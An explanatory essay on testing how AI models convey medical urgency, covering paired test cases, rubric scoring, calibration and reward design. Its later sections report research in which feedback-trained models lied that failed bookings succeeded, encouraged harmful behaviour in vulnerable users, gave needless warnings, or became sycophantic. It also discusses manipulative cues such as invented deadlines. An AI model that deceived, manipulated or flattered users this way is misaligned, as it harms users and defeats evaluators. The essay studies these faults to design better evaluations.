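A developer needs more than one urgent answer about carbon monoxide to know whether the assistant recognised the danger or tells everyone with a headache to leave the house. If the original message said that a family felt ill at home but better when they were out, the developer can send it again, changed to say that they felt just as ill when out. A virus is then much more likely, and a good assistant should no longer tell them all to leave.

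### Writing the cases and the answer key

A test of urgency should start with matched pairs of messages that differ only in what is at stake. Some pairs can change how likely the harm is, and others how reversible it is. For example, a buyer might ask about the same van from the same seller, but pay by bank transfer in one version and by a card with full refunds in the other. If passing a pair requires getting both versions right, an assistant that always urges immediate action passes no pairs, even though it gets half the messages right. A collection of unrelated cases can miss this fault, especially if most of them are emergencies.

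Experts should then write down the acceptable actions before anyone sees the assistant's answer, because a fluent answer can persuade a grader that its advice was reasonable. For *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) had five emergency doctors independently rate each of 667 cases, choosing either one of four urgency levels or two neighbouring ones. The doctors disagreed so much about 217 cases, nearly a third of the total, that the researchers excluded them from the accuracy scores, since any single right answer would have been more or less arbitrary.

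The answer key also needs a rule for conditional advice. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in online medical consultations, doesn't count "if it doesn't get better, then go" as a real referral when the patient needs to see someone in person. That seems right when the condition is vague, but not when the user can check it immediately.

### Two kinds of error

Tests should score answers that are too urgent separately from those that are not urgent enough, because the balance between the two can change while accuracy stays the same. Linzmayer and colleagues gave 12 models 527 clear cases in two formats, once asking for a level of urgency and once letting the model reply as it would to a user. GPT-5.4 was right 77.2% of the time in both formats. When it picked a level, 8.5% of its answers were not urgent enough and 14.2% were too urgent. When it replied as it would to a user, 17.8% were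 not urgent enough and 4.9% were too urgent.

All 12 models shifted in the same direction. Claude Opus 4.7 under-triaged 7.1% of the cases when it picked a triage level and 25.6% in conversation. So a model can choose the right level when asked for one and still write a reply that conveys a lower one. Another language model judged the conversational replies. It may have missed some urgency that a patient would have noticed, but it agreed with human raters at least as often as they agreed with each other.

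Counting only misses can also mislead an evaluator. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that outputs probabilities, on *CARE-Bench* cases. When Jev had to choose among four actions, it identified only 3 of the 37 cases that called for a question. When the researchers asked separately whether it had enough information, it identified 36 of them, but it also wrongly flagged 54 of the 98 cases that had enough information.

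The evaluator then has to state how bad each error is. *IyawoBench v2.0* ranked three models under three sets of penalties, and a different model came first under each. When missed emergencies carried the largest penalty, a rule that referred every patient immediately beat all the models. When needless referrals were penalised heavily, the top model was Llama 3.1 8B, which had referred 77 of 100 emergency patients for later that day instead of immediately. Half of the cases were emergencies, which favours a rule that refers everyone.

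### A more accurate assistant with worse results

None of these steps involves users, so the next step is to randomly assign people different answers to the same case and compare what they decide.

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people with leg pain ask for advice, and 100 of them need to see a doctor today. Nobody goes unless the assistant tells them to. Assistant A recommends the right step more often, but its long answers make that step hard to find, so only 60% of the people it tells to see a doctor go. Assistant B makes more mistakes but gives its advice clearly, and 90% of the people it tells to see a doctor go.

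| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that recommend the right step | 950 | 900 |
| People in danger whom it tells to stay at home | 5 | 10 |
| People not in danger whom it tells to go | 45 | 90 |
| People in danger who stay at home | 43 | 19 |
| Needless trips | 27 | 81 |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as 1 needless trip | 70 | 100 |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as 10 needless trips | 457 | 271 |
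| Total cost if a miss is as bad as 50 needless trips | 2,177 | 1,031 |

Judged by its answers, A makes half as many errors of each kind, so it would win whatever the costs. Judged by what people do, B is better when

43 × L + 27 > 19 × L + 81, which is the same as L > 2.25.

Someone who thinks a missed case is only twice as bad as a needless trip should still choose A, but almost everyone should choose B for a possible blood clot.

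Only a trial with people could measure the 60% and the 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large (57 people in danger who go, against 81), each group needs roughly 60 people in danger. That means about 600 users per group if one in ten is in danger, and about 3,600 if one in sixty is. Researchers need far fewer people if they use written scenarios. They have little choice but to do so for emergencies, because it would be unethical to give real patients an answer they expect to be worse.

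### After the conversation

People may decide to see a doctor and then find that the clinic has no appointments. Researchers can find obstacles like this by following up with people for a week or two, but would miss them if they only asked what people intended to do. They should include people who never sought care, and report how much the missing replies could change the result. If 70 out of 100 people reply and 40 of them saw a doctor, the true number is between 40 and 70, depending on how many of the 30 who didn't reply also saw one.

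An assistant could pass all of these steps by lying. If the invented six-hour limit on treating a clot led more people in danger to visit a clinic, it would improve both the trial and follow-up results. The last step is therefore to check the wording of the answers, including those that led to good decisions, for manipulative cues such as false deadlines and exaggerated threats. Counting the cues separately from their effects, as Akbulut and colleagues did, also catches manipulation that doesn't work.

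### HealthBench and scoring by checklist

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers mostly score answers against rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese test, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that an answer gains or loses points for each criterion it meets.

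GPT-4.1 grades the responses. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which uses rubrics to train models, reports that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average agreement among doctors in five of HealthBench's seven themes.

One theme is emergency referrals. You et al. found 453 conversations in it for which a majority of the doctors had agreed on a category. Of these, 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and in 180 the need for emergency care depended on facts the user hadn't given. This is a good mix for testing urgency because it penalises false alarms as well as missed emergencies. When five models had to name the category, the best, GPT Sol, labelled only 3 of the 134 non-emergencies as emergencies, but it recognised just 76% of the cases that depended on missing facts.

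These categories are broad, since "not an emergency" covers both a bruise and an infection that needs a doctor tomorrow. Linzmayer and colleagues sorted many of the same conversations into four levels. Of the 250 conversations with one clearly correct level, 188 called for going to the emergency department immediately and 14 called for a visit within 24–48 hours. An assistant that sent everybody to the emergency department would be right in 75% of these 250 conversations.

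A rubric also gives credit for what an answer contains, even if readers miss it. Suppose the rubric for the flyer with the sore calf gives 10 points for advising an examination today, 6 for saying that breathlessness needs an ambulance, and 4 for explaining the risk of a clot. An answer that includes all three earns 20 points whether it opens with the advice to get examined or puts it in the eleventh sentence, after a paragraph about stretching. If the evaluator instead counted how many readers would go to a clinic, the answer that opens with that advice would probably score much higher.

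But a rubric can catch a wrong drug dose that readers may not notice. Rubrics are also easy to reuse, and they help developers find which part of an answer to fix. A sensible developer would screen answers with rubrics before testing those that pass on people.

The criteria need careful wording. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that "appropriately recommends urgent care" leaves the grader to decide what counts as appropriate. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split up criteria that bundled several requirements, then regraded the same answers. Scores moved by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations, although the ranking of the six models stayed the same. Even a well-worded rubric measures only the answer. *MDIA* (2026), which reports results on a newer version of HealthBench for clinicians, warns that such scores can't replace studies of real outcomes.

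### Scoring a text by what its readers believe

The idea of scoring an assistant by its readers' forecasts comes largely from *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). Band, Li and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, if readers are 30% sure of each of many diagnoses after reading the model's text, about 30% of those diagnoses should be correct.

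In their method, a model writes a passage, a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and the model's reward depends on the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer:

reward = log(probability the reader gave to the correct answer).

This is a proper scoring rule, which means that the average reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose 5% of people in the user's situation have a clot. If the answer leaves readers thinking that the chance is 5%, the average reward is

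0.05 × log(0.05) + 0.95 × log(0.95) = −0.20.

If it leaves them thinking 20%, the average is −0.29, and if it leaves them thinking 1%, the average is −0.24. The model therefore scores lower if it either exaggerates a danger or plays it down.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model, on trivia questions. It first wrote several drafts of a paragraph for each request, and another model merged them into one paragraph, stating more confidence in claims that appeared in more of the drafts. Llama 2 learned to imitate the merged paragraphs. The researchers then trained it with the reward above, using a third model as the reader to avoid paying people to read every paragraph.

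People who read the results answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, about the same as readers of a version trained only for factual accuracy (59.6%). But the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 12 percentage points, compared with 40 for readers of the other version. On biomedical questions, with simulated readers, the gap fell from 62 points to 34, which is still very large. The human readers were also told to ignore what they already knew, which real users won't do.

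A proper scoring rule of this kind doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A reader who correctly believes that the chance of a clot is 5% still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. A model that estimates probabilities well can also still make bad choices. Of the five models in the *CARE-Bench* test by You and colleagues, Jev estimated probabilities with the smallest errors but came fourth at choosing the right action.

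### From beliefs to decisions

Some later work has focused on how assistants word their confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that estimates how confident an answer should be and rewrites its hedging phrases to match. This may make words like "probably" more accurate, but the calculation doesn't include the decisions readers make.

By contrast, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewarded correct decisions in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. They asked 2,452 volunteers to judge whether short texts came from a person or an AI, and gave them hints about what to look for. They used the resulting 21,263 judgements to train a simulator to predict how people would respond to a hint, then trained the model Qwen 3.6 to write hints that would lead people to the right judgement.

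The researchers then randomly assigned 1,277 people to different kinds of help. People were right 50.2% of the time with no hints, 55.2% with the best alternative, and 63.8% with the new hints. One of the alternatives had been trained on 18,891 choices people made about which explanation they preferred, so explanations that people like may do little to improve their decisions. The method also raised accuracy at guessing a politician's party from a speech, from 50.7% to 61.7%.

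The same study gives a strong reason not to replace human readers with a language model when testing answers. With the original hints, people were right 51.3% of the time, while Qwen 3.6 simulating a participant was right 76.4%. A developer who tested medical answers on a language model could easily conclude that a confusing answer was clear.

Little was at stake in these tasks, and both kinds of mistake counted equally. It is also unclear whether people understood the texts better. For AI-written texts, 81.4% of the new hints pointed to signs of AI authorship, compared with under 40% for the other methods. People may have just followed the slant of the hints, which would help them only when the hints leaned toward the right answer.

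### What a model can learn from user feedback

A model that learns to steer people towards correct answers could also learn to steer them towards whatever else is rewarded. If it were rewarded for the number of users who followed its advice to see a doctor, it could score higher by frightening people. If it were rewarded instead for how pleased users felt at the end of the conversation, it would probably score well by telling everyone with a sore calf that they had a strain.

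Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how this can happen. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the dangers when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, because those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings.

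In conversations resembling therapy, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them from information about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A test that averaged over all users could easily miss this. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often did not change.

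The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying, but the model began talking users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. So the model had learned to give needless warnings because they earned better ratings than admitting an error.

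When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. So developers shouldn't be reassured when a model's stated reason for exaggerating a danger is the user's own good.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup with harmful activities was unrealistic. But a milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed to the problem along with other changes. OpenAI also uses these ratings to test new models on a small number of users, but a test based on the same signal as the training is poorly suited to catching this fault.

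### Better rewards

Developers could reward assistants for how well users understand their situation, rather than for whether they follow the advice. After reading an answer about a sore calf, users could say how likely they think a clot is, what might happen if they waited, and which new symptom would make them call an ambulance. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) uses a similar method for science news, comparing readers' answers to the same questions before and after they read an article. An answer that exaggerated the risk would lose points because users would overestimate the chance of a clot, even if it sent more of them to a clinic. A reassuring answer that left out breathlessness would also lose points, because users might not know to call an ambulance if it developed.

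A quiz on whether users understood the advice is harder to game than a satisfaction rating, but a model could still learn to write for the quiz. Users who pass may also stay at home when they should leave, so the developer still has to check their decisions against the correct ones.

Limits on wording also help. For instance, a developer can penalise answers that contain deadlines with no factual basis. But a model trained against a list of forbidden tactics may learn one that isn't on the list, as the booking model did. Developers would be wise to keep at least one check out of training, and to run it on conversations with the most suggestible users as well as on a random sample.

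Another remedy is to wait before asking people what they think. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants in two ways, with a language model playing the customer. The simulated customer rated one assistant immediately after the conversation, and rated the other only after learning whether the product met its requirements, such as having an 8K screen. The researchers then tested both assistants on 200 people.

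| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally right after the conversation, so those ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the better one. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

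Delayed ratings work better for advice about purchases than for advice about rare dangers. Suppose sixty people have sore calves after a flight and one of them has a clot. If the assistant tells them all to rest, 59 recover and might later give it five stars, while the one with the clot gives it one star, for an average of 4.9. If it sends them all to a clinic, the 59 who wasted an afternoon might give it three stars and the other five, for an average of 3.0. Training on these ratings would teach the assistant to reassure everyone. Yet if a missed clot is as bad as 100 wasted afternoons, sending all sixty to the clinic is better, because it wastes only 59.

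Star ratings can't reflect that difference, because in this example a missed clot loses only twice as many stars as a wasted afternoon, and someone who dies of a clot leaves no rating. A developer who trains on what happened to users should therefore count missed clots and needless trips, and weight each by its stated harm.
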